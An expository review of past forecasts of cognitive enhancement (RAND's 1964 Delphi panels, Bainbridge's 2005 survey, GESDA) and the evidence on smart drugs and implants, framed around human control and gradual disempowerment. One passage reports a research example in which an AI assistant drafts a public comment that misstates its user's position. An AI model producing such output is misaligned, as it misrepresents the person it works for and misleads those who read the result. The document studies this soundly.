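# Forecasts of human cognitive enhancement and their consequences for human control

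## The basic ideas of cognitive enhancement, forecasting and human control

Cognitive enhancement is any means of raising a healthy person's ability to learn, remember, reason or decide. People already use methods such as coffee, memory tricks and AI assistants, and possible future methods include brain implants and the genetic selection of embryos. Since the 1960s, expert panels and individual forecasters have estimated when the stronger methods will arrive and how much they will matter. These forecasts are relevant to human control, meaning people's power to steer outcomes. Some writers expect that more intelligent people would be better able to manage advanced AI, while others expect that people who hand more of their thinking to machines will have less control.

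Writers disagree about what counts as cognitive enhancement. Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, define it broadly as the extension of the mind's core capacities through better information processing, inside or outside the head. Their definition includes schooling, e-mail and peer-reviewed journals. Medical and ethical writing usually defines it more narrowly. Prince (2026), in *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy*, confines the term to technologies that aim to improve capacities such as memory and attention in healthy people, and *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* separates it from "compensatory enhancement", which makes up for an illness or disability. The distinction matters when judging forecasts, because an implant that lets a paralysed person type is a medical success but is little evidence of what the same implant would do for anyone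 else. The distinction is not always clear, however. Bostrom and Roache point to treatments that would keep an old person's mind at full performance, which could count as either enhancement or compensation.

### The main routes

Chemicals are the oldest means of cognitive enhancement. Glucose and caffeine have both improved cognition in multiple trials, according to *Brain augmentation and neuroscience technologies*, and healthy people also take prescription drugs in the hope of concentrating better or staying alert. They usually take methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, or modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy.

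Brain stimulation uses electricity to change how brain tissue works. Transcranial stimulation passes a weak current through the skull from electrodes on the scalp, while deep brain stimulation uses electrodes that surgeons place inside the brain. A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. This adds a channel for information, and Prince lists larger memory, faster processing and new kinds of sensory experience among the hopes for such interfaces.

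The genetic routes act before birth. In embryo selection, genetic predictions for several embryos are compared to choose which one to implant. The prediction is a polygenic score, Σ βᵢxᵢ, which sums the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Here xᵢ is the number of copies of variant i that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and βᵢ is the estimated effect of one copy. Selection can only pick from the genetic combinations in the parents' embryos. Gene editing changes the DNA itself, so in principle it could introduce variants that neither parent has. But Prince finds no empirical evidence yet that it can enhance human cognition, noting that the successful experiments are mostly on animals and that human cognition depends on a great many genes. With either method, someone else makes the choice, and the child who might benefit takes about two decades to reach adulthood.

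Intelligence augmentation is cognitive enhancement through tools outside the body, from notation and software to AI assistants. In 2009 Bostrom and Roache judged that the most dramatic gains to date had come from non-biomedical means such as computing. They also contrasted biomedical methods, which typically improved performance on some test task by 10 to 20%, with memory techniques, which could improve it by 1,000% or more, but only on narrow feats of memorisation. A drug that slightly improves working memory might help with everything that relies on working memory, so a small gain in a general ability can be worth more than a huge gain in a narrow one. General-purpose AI assistants don't fit this contrast well, because one tool now helps with drafting, calculation, programming and personal advice.

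Cognitive offloading is leaving a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Computer Weekly, acknowledges that this can free attention for other things. It also cites research pointing to possible long-term effects on people's cognitive skills, and links offloading to a reduced ability to act autonomously.

### From man-computer symbiosis to the Singularity

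The idea that computers might make people more intelligent, as well as becoming intelligent themselves, is almost as old as AI research. In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded what he did during the hours he worked and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures. When he compared six experiments on the intelligibility of speech, it took him several hours to put the data on one scale and a few seconds to see the answer. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate.

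*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a close partnership between people and computers. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and machines would do the routine work in between. This division of labour kept control with the human partner, although Licklider added the qualification "at least in the early years". He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that militarily significant machine thinking would begin in 1980. Licklider reckoned that this would leave five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

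Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, turned the idea into a research programme at the Stanford Research Institute. By augmentation he meant increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with artifacts, language and methods of working, and he doubted that raw intelligence limited most people's effectiveness. In his example, an architect works at a screen with a computer "clerk" that draws the excavation as he specifies it. The clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

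Engelbart also tested the idea in reverse, by making a tool worse. He tied a pencil to a brick and found that his writing became slower and less precise, and larger whenever he hurried. He argued that a civilisation with no better pencil would have kept different records and developed different concepts. The experiment shows only the effect on handwriting, as he more or less conceded. But the broader idea that the tools people use to handle symbols shape how they think recurs in current disputes about AI assistants.

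In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought its value would be immense, "although the sign is uncertain". Until it was built, he expected that the best intellectual work might come from people and machines in very close collaboration, so he saw augmentation as a stage on the way to ultraintelligent machines.

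In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) presented augmentation and AI as rival routes to superhuman intelligence. He listed four ways it might arise: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called the human route "Intelligence Amplification" and thought it was probably easier, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in people. He suggested projects such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. He also considered direct links to the brain. He estimated that even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second if the electrodes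 could be placed precisely enough.

Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying people was clearly safer than building AI, but concluded that he could not say so. He thought that amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and that humans have inherited from evolution a tendency toward deadly competition that a newly designed mind might lack. He also disagreed with Good about control, arguing that the machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge quoted Good's view that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge's own forecast was for 2005 to 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

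### What a forecast of enhancement can be about

A forecast may address whether a method can work at all, when it will work, how large the effect will be, how many people will use it, or whether they will be better off. These questions are often combined in a single phrase, such as "smart drugs by 2030", but answering one tells us very little about the others.

When a panel forecasts the year in which drugs will raise intelligence, its members may have in mind a gain of two IQ points or thirty, unless the question specified the size. Test designers scale IQ scores so that the population average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around that average, is usually 15 points. About two-thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115, and a gain of one standard deviation would lift an average person above roughly 84% of the population.

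The size of a drug's effect on a test does not measure its benefit. Bostrom and Roache warn that a drug might improve performance on the laboratory task while slightly worsening performance on tasks that nobody tested, or might lose its effect with long use. A stimulant that keeps a student awake also prevents the memory consolidation that happens during sleep. Colzato, Hommel and Beste (2020) complain in *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* that research has concentrated strongly on benefits and that scientists do not understand the possible adverse effects well enough. A drug can also benefit one person without benefiting society. If it only moves a student up the class ranking, someone else moves down. Bostrom and Roache nevertheless expect a real gain to society from an increase of even a few IQ points. They base this on economic models that estimate the cost of small losses of intelligence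 from lead in drinking water, which they apply in reverse.

The use of cognitive enhancers depends on more than whether they work. Estimates of how many healthy people use them run from 2% to 45.6% across the international samples that Prince cites, a range too wide for any single figure to mean much. *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* describes the evidence that smart drugs work as rather mixed, so people evidently take them without waiting for proof. A drug that works can also go unused. Bostrom and Roache noted that regulators license medicines for diseases, so a company with a safe drug purely for healthy people would have had great difficulty bringing it to market.

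How forecasters collect opinions affects what conclusions their results can support. In a Delphi study, anonymous experts answer questions, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again over several rounds. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the method in a well-known 1964 study. Anonymity reduces the influence of famous experts, but answers may still converge because people dislike being the outlier. Panels usually report a median (the middle answer) and a quartile range (the span that holds the middle half of the answers). A median of 2050 with a quartile range of 2035 to 2090 means that about a quarter of the panel expected the event before 2035 and another quarter expected it after 2090 or never.

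A canvassing is a survey of invited people who do not form a random sample, so its percentages describe only those who replied. Some recent projects instead use superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate, scored predictions. That record usually comes from questions that resolved within a few years, so it is weaker evidence of their accuracy about 2060 than about next year. Forecasters also often need a date for AI to compare with the date for enhancement. Many surveys use the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task, or nearly every task, better and more cheaply than human workers. The exact wording differs between surveys, so their median dates may not refer to the same thing.

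### Three senses of human control

"Control" is as slippery as "enhancement", and much argument about the future of human control slides between different meanings of it.

One meaning of human control is control over one's own decisions. A woman weighing a job offer has it if she understands the terms, judges them by what matters to her, and acts on that judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, similarly describe people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. On this account, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill but no control. Deferring to another's advice reduces control only if it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions at odds with one's own values. The same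 test applies to the choice to enhance oneself, and Prince doubts that the wish for higher intelligence is always authentic in societies that distribute rewards by intelligence.

People can also have or lack control over institutions. Residents exercise it when they vote out a council for closing the library. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because of deliberate acts such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and a state that relies on taxing its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to do so.

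Control over the behaviour of AI systems is narrower and more technical. For example, a man tells the AI assistant that manages his e-mail to stop sending messages, and it stops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as ASIS International summarises it, describes the extreme failure as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control. It notes that some experts consider this implausible, while others think it likely enough to worry about. Controlling AI systems does not guarantee that people will keep control of their institutions, because a government with perfectly obedient AI could use it to make elections irrelevant.

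Disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them, whether sudden or gradual. In the more familiar sudden version, AI systems seize power. In the gradual version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, firms and governments replace people with cheaper and better machines, one function at a time, and people lose influence without anyone seizing power. People might even grow richer through investments or state payments while their influence over what the economy produces shrinks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms behind two such scenarios, including this one. Sharma and colleagues describe a smaller, "situational" disempowerment that may last no longer than one conversation, though they argue that repeated instances compound.

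They also give an example in which a person gains ability and loses control at the same moment. A town is considering a development that would clear a forest. A resident wants to protect the forest but is short of time, so asks an AI assistant to draft a comment for the public consultation. The assistant writes faster and more persuasively than the resident could have, but it misstates the resident's position, and the resident sends the comment anyway. The resident can still write as well as before, and the assistant would have stopped or revised the text on request, so the resident was able to control the AI system. Yet the council now has a well-argued letter, under the resident's name, for something the resident does not believe, and its persuasiveness increases the harm to the forest.

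## Expert panels' dates and ratings for enhancement, 1964 to 2026

The year after Engelbart published his plan for augmenting human intellect, the RAND Corporation began asking experts when such technologies would arrive. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) includes their median dates for drugs that raise intelligence, direct links between brains and computers, and machines that do well on IQ tests. Later panels have dated similar developments, and one also scored how beneficial each would be. The expected date for enhancing people through brain implants has moved further away over the decades. Even people who promote these technologies gave some uses lukewarm benefit scores.

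### How the RAND panels worked

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and seven more were RAND consultants. The outsiders included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor. Most respondents were engineers (20), physical scientists (17), mathematicians and logicians (14) or economists (12). The published breakdown has no category for doctors or biologists, who would have been well placed to judge a drug that raises intelligence.

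Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart and averaged 14 or 15 replies per round.

In the first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to list breakthroughs that were "both urgently needed and feasible within the next 50 years", and they reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second, panel members spread their probability for each item over a series of time intervals. Gordon and Helmer used these to work out each person's "break-even" date, the year by which that person gave the item an even chance of happening. Panel members were to date gradual changes from the point when the effect on society would no longer be negligible. In the third questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer reported the ten items on which the panel roughly agreed, returned to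 17 of the others, and asked people with unusually early or late dates for their reasons. In the fourth, they presented the majority's view alongside the dissenters' reasons and asked everyone to estimate again.

Gordon and Helmer illustrated the process with drugs that alter personality. The item began as popular use of "personality control drugs", with a median date of 2050. They reworded it to mean widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, and the median fell to 2000. For the last round, they specified that alcohol didn't count and gave the panel the dissenters' argument that the drugs would take 50 years or more, because research had barely begun and a hostile public would cause delays. Despite this argument, the median fell to 1983.

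Gordon and Helmer could not say how much of the shift came from the new wording and how much from people changing their minds. The respondents also changed between rounds. Fewer than one in ten of the science panel's participants answered all four questionnaires, and 47% answered only one. A Delphi study is meant to show what a group thinks after considering its members' reasons, but each round here partly recorded the views of a different group.

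### The 1964 dates

The table gives the final dates for the items closest to cognitive enhancement and to the delegation of thinking to machines.

| Development | Panel | Median | Quartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management, for industrial and national planning | Automation | 1979 | 1977 to 1997 |
| Widely accepted use of drugs that change personality | Science | 1983 | 1980 to 2000 |
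| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | Automation | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by modifying genes | Science | 2000 | 1990 to 2010 |
| Direct brain-computer link that extends intelligence | Automation | 2010 | 1985 to 2600 |
| Drugs that raise intelligence | Science | about 2012 | plotted on a chart only |
| Direct brain-computer link that extends intelligence | Science | 2020 | 1990 to never |
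| Education by recording information directly on the brain | Science | 2600 | 1997 to never |

The item on intelligence drugs excluded dietary supplements and anything that improved thinking only temporarily, so a stimulant such as caffeine would not have counted. It covered only the feasibility of such drugs and named no size of gain, whereas the item on personality drugs covered widespread use, so the two dates are not directly comparable. The panel first saw the intelligence item in the third questionnaire, so it discussed that item less than most. A minority answered "never", arguing that drugs do not affect the basic connections in the brain.

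Gordon and Helmer called the brain-computer link "symbiosis", Licklider's word for a partnership between a person and a computer, but their item specified something more physical, "direct electromechanical interaction" between the brain and a computing machine. Two panels estimated when this would happen, and both remained deeply divided. Each questionnaire drew about 15 replies, so a quarter of a panel was about four people, and one or two of them could make the difference between an upper quartile of 2600 and one of "never". The organisers had compressed the time scale beyond 2020 and warned that precise dates so far ahead meant little. The median of 2600 for recording information on the brain is best read as "not in any future we can foresee".

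Some disagreement was to be expected, because forecasts of more distant events vary more. Gordon and Helmer found that when the median date was *x* years ahead, the quartile range was on average about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years ahead. The science panel's median for the brain-computer link was 56 years away, so by this rule the range should have been roughly 2001 to 2057. The actual range began eleven years earlier and had no end date. Gordon and Helmer cited this item as one on which several rounds of questions had failed to produce agreement.

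The panel's answers on the IQ machine, by contrast, converged. The organisers first described it as "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and the range of answers extended to "never". They replaced this with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and later added that "comprehends" meant only that it could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. After these clarifications helped the panel to agree, the quartile range shrank to 16 years, the narrowest in the table. But no machine could do this in 1990 or in 2000, so the panel agreed most closely on a date that was decades too early.

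The automation panel's median forecasts put a machine with a very high IQ score 20 years before a direct link that would let people extend their own intelligence.

### What the 1964 panels expected for human control

The earliest date in the table concerns control over institutions. The automation panel expected automatic management decision-making to be widespread in industrial and national planning by 1979. It expected legislation by automated referendum between 1990 and 2010. Neither item covered whether people could overrule the machine, which matters more for human control than the date. Automated decision-making also spreads gradually, and Gordon and Helmer later regretted asking for a specific date for changes of this kind.

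They listed the ideas that had surprised them, including "an actual symbiosis of man and machine" and the use of computers as "colleagues" rather than servants or slaves. The science panel had considered the "colleagues" idea as one of eight possible trends in the way scientists work. It strongly agreed that four of the eight were both desirable and likely, including automated information retrieval and more support for basic research, but computers as colleagues was not among them. For Licklider, people set the goals and machines did the routine work, but a colleague may also help set the goals.

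Gordon and Helmer expected, based on the automation forecasts, that only the very ablest people would be needed to run an automated economy, and that a majority might become "economically useless". They thought a democratic society might then need "profoundly revolutionary" measures to keep flourishing. A third of the automation panel expected social upheaval, but most members thought countermeasures such as retraining would prevent the worst. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a related argument six decades later, but emphasizes the influence people lose when institutions no longer need their work. Gordon and Helmer were more concerned with unemployment and the loss of purpose.

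The drug forecasts raised a question about people's control over their own decisions, although nobody on the panels seems to have treated it that way. In *The Futurists*, a Time essay from the 1960s, Helmer imagined people buying anti-grouch pills at the corner drugstore and slipping them into a grouchy husband's or wife's coffee. The drug would work as intended, but the spouse would have no say in taking it. The weapons panel considered more hostile versions of the same thing, including opinion manipulation and biological agents that destroy the will to resist. It also considered mind reading.

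### Criticism of the Delphi method

Gordon and Helmer did not claim that their dates were reliable, and they published a long list of faults in their study. The panels' membership was unstable, and many questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous. Each panel's subject was so broad that less informed answers diluted well-informed ones, and volunteers from other panels made this worse. Gordon and Helmer also felt that they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons and let the rest of the panel criticise those reasons, even if it took another round.

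Another weakness is that only the weapons panel gave two sets of dates, one assuming that things went on as they were and the other assuming a crash programme. For more than half of the weapon systems, its members expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. The science and automation panels gave no separate dates for the two assumptions, so a late date for intelligence drugs could mean that the panel thought the problem was hard or that it expected nobody to fund the work.

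Sackman, also writing for RAND, went much further in *Delphi Assessment* (1974). After examining about 150 Delphi studies, he concluded that the conventional method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The studies' organisers had no consistent way of deciding who was an expert, and experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. He also rejected the claim that repeated rounds produce real consensus, calling the result "manipulated group suggestion". Gordon and Helmer had accepted that reporting the group's answers exerts mild social pressure, but thought this better than the pressure of meeting face to face with a prominent authority in the room.

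Sackman wanted governments and companies to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked. He acknowledged that he had not systematically compared Delphi with other methods, such as extrapolating trends, and he described his verdict on the results of most Delphi studies as suggested but not proven.

Some experimental evidence supported the method. Dalkey and Brown, both of RAND, reported that systematic procedures had shown distinct advantages over less formal ways of pooling a group's judgements. Most of the experiments used almanac questions, whose answers the participants did not know but could have found in a reference book. Such questions are a fair test of whether a group can estimate an existing quantity, but a weak test of whether it can predict when something will be invented, because no participant has any experience of the answer.

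Following up old forecasts is a more direct test. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes how researchers asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

RAND's own review of the 1964 study is more favorable. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) counts artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automated translation among the many predictions that came true. But this ignores when they came true. The science panel's median date for automated translators was in the early 1970s, decades before they were good enough for everyday use. If forecasters get credit whenever an event eventually happens, a forecast of almost anything physically possible can never fail. Bauman also notes that the population panel expected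 about 8 billion people by 2100, but the world had 7.8 billion by 2020, so the 1964 panels did not always overestimate the pace of change.

*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, also from 1977, defends long-range forecasting on grounds other than accuracy. It argues that forecasts are often unavoidably inaccurate, and that people should judge them by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. By this standard, the 1964 study was useful on the brain-computer link. Several rounds of clarification left the panels as divided as before, which suggests that the disagreement was real and did not come only from a badly worded question. The study did worse on the IQ machine, because removing the ambiguity made the panel look far more certain than it had reason to be.

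### Bainbridge's dates and benefit scores

In *Survey of NBIC Applications* (2005), the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation consulted 26 contributors to a series of American reports on "converging technologies". The reports promoted the idea that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC) would merge and transform human abilities. Bainbridge gave the contributors 76 applications drawn from the reports, a much longer list than the RAND study's. They estimated when each application would be substantially achieved and scored how beneficial it would be, from 0 to 10. He reported the median date and mean score for each.

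The 1964 and 2005 dates differ slightly in kind. Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each person gave an event a 50% chance. Bainbridge asked when each application might be achieved and reported no probabilities. He also described no rounds of feedback, so his figures summarise separate opinions. He said that nobody could expect the contributors to predict the dates accurately, and he presented their answers as a record of their professional judgement of how much progress was still needed.

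| Application | Median date | Mean benefit score |
|---|---|---|
| **Enhancing or matching the brain** | | |
| Devices connected to the nervous system that significantly enhance senses, movement and cognition | 2030 | 6.8 |
| Fast, broadband interfaces between brains and machines | 2030 | 6.4 |
| Safe, non-addictive brain drugs that cure mental illness and expand artistic expression | 2030 | 7.0 |
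| Techniques that largely remove the limits on how much information a person can absorb | 2040 | 6.6 |
| Memory enhancement, for example by external storage or nerve growth factors | 2050 | 6.9 |
| Machines functionally equivalent to the human brain | 2085 | 5.6 |
| **Information tools** | | |
| Instant access, anywhere, to information tailored to the user | 2015 | 8.3 |
| Faster and more reliable learning for people of all abilities | 2020 | 8.4 |
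| A personal AI adviser on the user's feelings and decision options | 2025 | 7.0 |
| **Health and basic needs** | | |
| Wearable sensors that report on health and surroundings | 2015 | 8.7 |
| A more durable, healthier and more energetic body | 2025 | 8.5 |
| The technical means to ensure enough food, clean air and clean water | 2030 | 9.2 |
| Assistive technologies that largely overcome blindness, deafness and immobility | 2035 | 8.8 |

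The contributors rated direct brain enhancement about one and a half to two points below most of the health and information tools. Food, air and water scored highest on the list. Brain-equivalent machines scored lower than every brain enhancement in the table.

Similar hardware could score differently depending on its purpose. Devices that enhance people's senses, movement and thinking scored 6.8, while assistive technologies for people who cannot see, hear or move scored 8.8. Contributors evidently saw more benefit in restoring a lost ability than in adding a new one. Many medical and ethical writers make the same distinction between compensation and enhancement.

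Military uses scored even lower. Modifying soldiers' biochemistry to help them endure sleep deprivation and perform better scored 5.5. Weapons that respond to a soldier's thoughts, perhaps before the thoughts have fully formed, scored 4.5, the lowest of all 76 applications. These weapons would rely on much the same kind of interface as the item that scored 6.4, whose description also mentioned military superiority, alongside sports and art. A score for "brain-computer interfaces" in general would therefore mean little without specifying who uses them and for what. The weapons item also bears directly on human control, because a system that acts on a half-formed thought leaves the soldier no time to reconsider.

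Broad wording raised the scores. The statement that converging technologies would "greatly expand human cognition and communication" scored 7.8, higher than any specific brain technology in the table. This may be partly because it included communication, which the contributors valued highly elsewhere, but people also find it easier to favour better thinking in general than a particular device in their own heads.

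Several items included a benefit as part of the forecast. In the genetics item, the ability to control human, animal and plant genetics would "greatly benefit human welfare", and a broad ethical consensus would develop along the way. It still scored only 6.2. Contributors who accepted this wording should have scored it much higher, so many probably doubted that the technology would develop as described.

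One item directly concerned people's control over their own abilities. It described a society that neither stereotypes some people as disabled nor praises others as talented, and that gives everybody the right to decide what abilities they want to have. It scored only 6.0, and its median date was 2070. On these estimates, people would have enhancing devices for four decades before society recognised a general right to choose their abilities.

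The contributors also reversed the order of events that the RAND automation panel had expected. The 1964 panel expected a machine that could score 150 on an IQ test 20 years before a direct brain link, while the 2005 contributors expected enhancing devices 55 years before a machine equivalent to the brain. Part of the reversal comes from the definitions, since a machine could get that score without matching everything a brain does. The choice of respondents may also have contributed, since few of them worked in AI, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*. The respondents it lists as examples include a director at the National Science Foundation, an employee of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and someone from HP's laboratories.

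### GESDA's horizons

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation, maintains a "radar" of emerging science that draws on the opinions of researchers in each field. GESDA's *Cognitive Enhancement* describes what could plausibly happen over 5, 10 and 25 years. It gives no quartile ranges, so readers cannot tell how far the researchers disagreed.

GESDA's five- and ten-year forecasts for implanted brain-computer interfaces are mainly medical. Within five years, it expects implants with 10,000 electrodes to help people with spinal-cord injuries. Within ten, it expects implants with up to 50,000 electrodes to reach deeper parts of the brain and relieve pain or manage mood, and it also foresees battlefield uses. It forecasts cognitive enhancement through implants only at 25 years, when "whole-brain interfaces" would have millions of electrodes. Present implants are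 mostly rigid and dry, while brain tissue is soft and moves. Over the same 25 years, GESDA expects flexible materials that the body tolerates to make it safer to implant devices for enhancement as well as treatment.

These horizons don't fit together perfectly, because GESDA elsewhere expects recording from the whole brain to remain a challenge even after 25 years, given the enormous amount of data. It also regards a true fusion of brain and computer as out of reach for the foreseeable future, since brains differ so much that engineers would have to model each one neuron by neuron. A "whole-brain interface" must therefore be more modest than it sounds. The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so even ten million electrodes would provide only about one for every 8,600 neurons.

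GESDA's timetable, compared with those of the earlier panels, suggests that enhancement through implants is still about as far away as it was two decades ago. The RAND science panel expected a direct link by 2020. Bainbridge's contributors, answering in about 2005, expected enhancing devices by 2030, some 25 years ahead. GESDA's 25-year horizon falls around the middle of the century. Some of the delay is due to the descriptions becoming more demanding, and a device with a modest enhancing effect could arrive well before one with millions of electrodes. But nothing in the series shows experts moving the date earlier as the technology improves.

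GESDA is more optimistic about tools outside the skull. It notes that glasses and earbuds with sensors already collect physiological data, which AI could use to support or take over mental tasks. Within 25 years, it expects less invasive devices to give people "personal daemons" that offer virtual support, much like the AI adviser that Bainbridge's contributors expected by 2025. Both enhancements depend on a system that has a great deal of information about its user and influences the user's decisions.

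GESDA discusses the consequences for control more openly than the earlier panels. It asks who may read from a brain or write to it, and who owns the data. It also warns that dependence on the technology could weaken people's natural abilities. It raises the possibility of advertisements delivered directly to the brain and of "identity hacking" after 2050. Someone with a brain implant might think faster than anyone alive today but have less control over their own decisions, because other people could tamper with their wishes.

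### Separating benefit, importance and likelihood

GESDA also rates each field's "Anticipation Potential", which combines the significance of possible advances with the potential for useful action now. A high rating is not a prediction of a good outcome. GESDA says the systems for altering brain activity have lower ratings because they are already mature and in use. A separate chart shows how researchers expect each field to affect people, society and the planet. It measures impact, which can include harmful effects such as those of advertising directly to the brain.

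Suppose a technology has likelihood *p* of arriving by a given year and benefit *V* if it arrives, where *V* can be negative. Its expected benefit is *p* × *V*, while its importance depends on the size of *V*, whether the effect is good or bad. An implant that is certain to arrive and equally likely to have a value of +8 or −8 has an expected benefit of zero, but it would be very important for a government to prepare for it. A single "priority score" would not show why the implant was a priority.

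Bainbridge's scale starts at 0, so a contributor who thought a technology useless and one who thought it disastrous might both have given it the lowest score. The mean also hides disagreement. A score of 5.6 for brain-equivalent machines could mean that nearly everyone was mildly positive, or that half the contributors gave 10 and the other half averaged 1.2. These two results would call for very different policies.

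People also tend to confuse the quantities themselves. The first RAND questionnaire encouraged this by asking the science panel for breakthroughs that were both needed and feasible. The automation panel rated ten remedies for unemployment separately for effectiveness, desirability and probability, and Gordon and Helmer found that the average ratings were highly correlated. Creating new kinds of jobs rated well on all three, while laws to protect household and service jobs from automation rated badly. This may be because governments tend to adopt the best measures, but it is at least as plausible that panel members expected what they hoped for.

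That tendency matters more when a panel consists of enthusiasts. Bainbridge's contributors had written or presented the ideas they were rating, and Bainbridge described the converging-technologies programme as a potential successor to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal research effort. An early date and a high score could help attract money. Gordon and Helmer had warned in general terms that a respondent might become a "would-be manipulator of the future".

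They did show that a forecast which influences events can still be logically consistent. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event once someone has announced that its probability is *x*. If announcing a high probability attracts funding, *f*(*x*) rises with *x*. As long as *f* is continuous and stays between 0 and 1, there is at least one value *x*₀ where *f*(*x*₀) = *x*₀, and an honest forecaster can announce that value without making it false. With a rising curve there may be several such values, so a low forecast and a high one could each be correct. The argument does not guarantee that forecasters have honest motives.

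Enthusiasts' answers are still informative in some ways, because enthusiasts know what their field is trying to build. General optimism also distorts comparisons within a panel less than it distorts the dates or scores themselves. If everyone adds two points to every score, the ranking stays the same. Low scores from enthusiasts are especially informative because they run against the respondents' interests. Here, people who had helped to promote the merging of brains and machines gave thought-controlled weapons an average of 4.5 out of 10. That average does not show how the public, or the people targeted by the weapons, would rate the same technologies.

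## What drugs, brain stimulation and implants have done for healthy people

The 1964 panels' median dates for intelligence drugs and a direct brain-computer link have passed, and Bainbridge's first date for enhancement through implants is about three years away. Stimulant drugs have given healthy people small gains on some laboratory tests, but in one trial they made people work longer and less effectively on a harder problem. Implants now let some people with paralysis type, steer a cursor and speak through a computer. Their makers are testing them on patients, so there is no direct evidence that an implant would improve a healthy person's thinking.

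### Small gains from stimulants and modafinil

Trials of cognitive enhancers use different tests, so researchers compare gains by expressing them in standard deviations. The usual measure is *d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀)/*s*, where *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the average scores on the drug and on a placebo, and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. A version called *g* corrects for small samples. An effect of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small, would lift an average person to about the 58th percentile.

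*Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* pools 48 studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate, with 1,409 participants. The drugs slightly improved people's ability to hold back an automatic response and their memory of what they had just learned. The effect on memory after a longer delay was medium-sized, but favourable results seem to have been more likely to be published. A small gain in working memory was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. The paper concludes that the effect on healthy people is "probably modest", and that users may be taking stimulants more for energy and motivation than for cognition.

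Planning and decision-making would matter most to anyone hoping for a drug that raises intelligence. *Neurocognitive enhancement or impairment* found neither improvement nor harm in these abilities from stimulants, although few studies had measured them. Stimulants improved accuracy on tests of processing speed by *g* = 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.49), which would move an average person to about the 61st percentile.

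*The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) combines 19 placebo-controlled trials of single doses of modafinil in people who were not short of sleep, and the overall benefit was small. In a separate set of 14 studies, the average gain was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

*Pills or Push-Ups?* cites a very different figure from an earlier meta-analysis, which gave methylphenidate an effect of *d* = 1.4, enough to take an average person past the 90th percentile. But in the early trials, methylphenidate seems to have improved mainly memory. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* reports no significant improvement in attention or executive function (the mental control needed to plan and switch between tasks), and finds a "stark discrepancy" between people's expectations of smart drugs and the drugs' actual effects.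 Even *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that drugs work no better than computer training, exercise or sleep.

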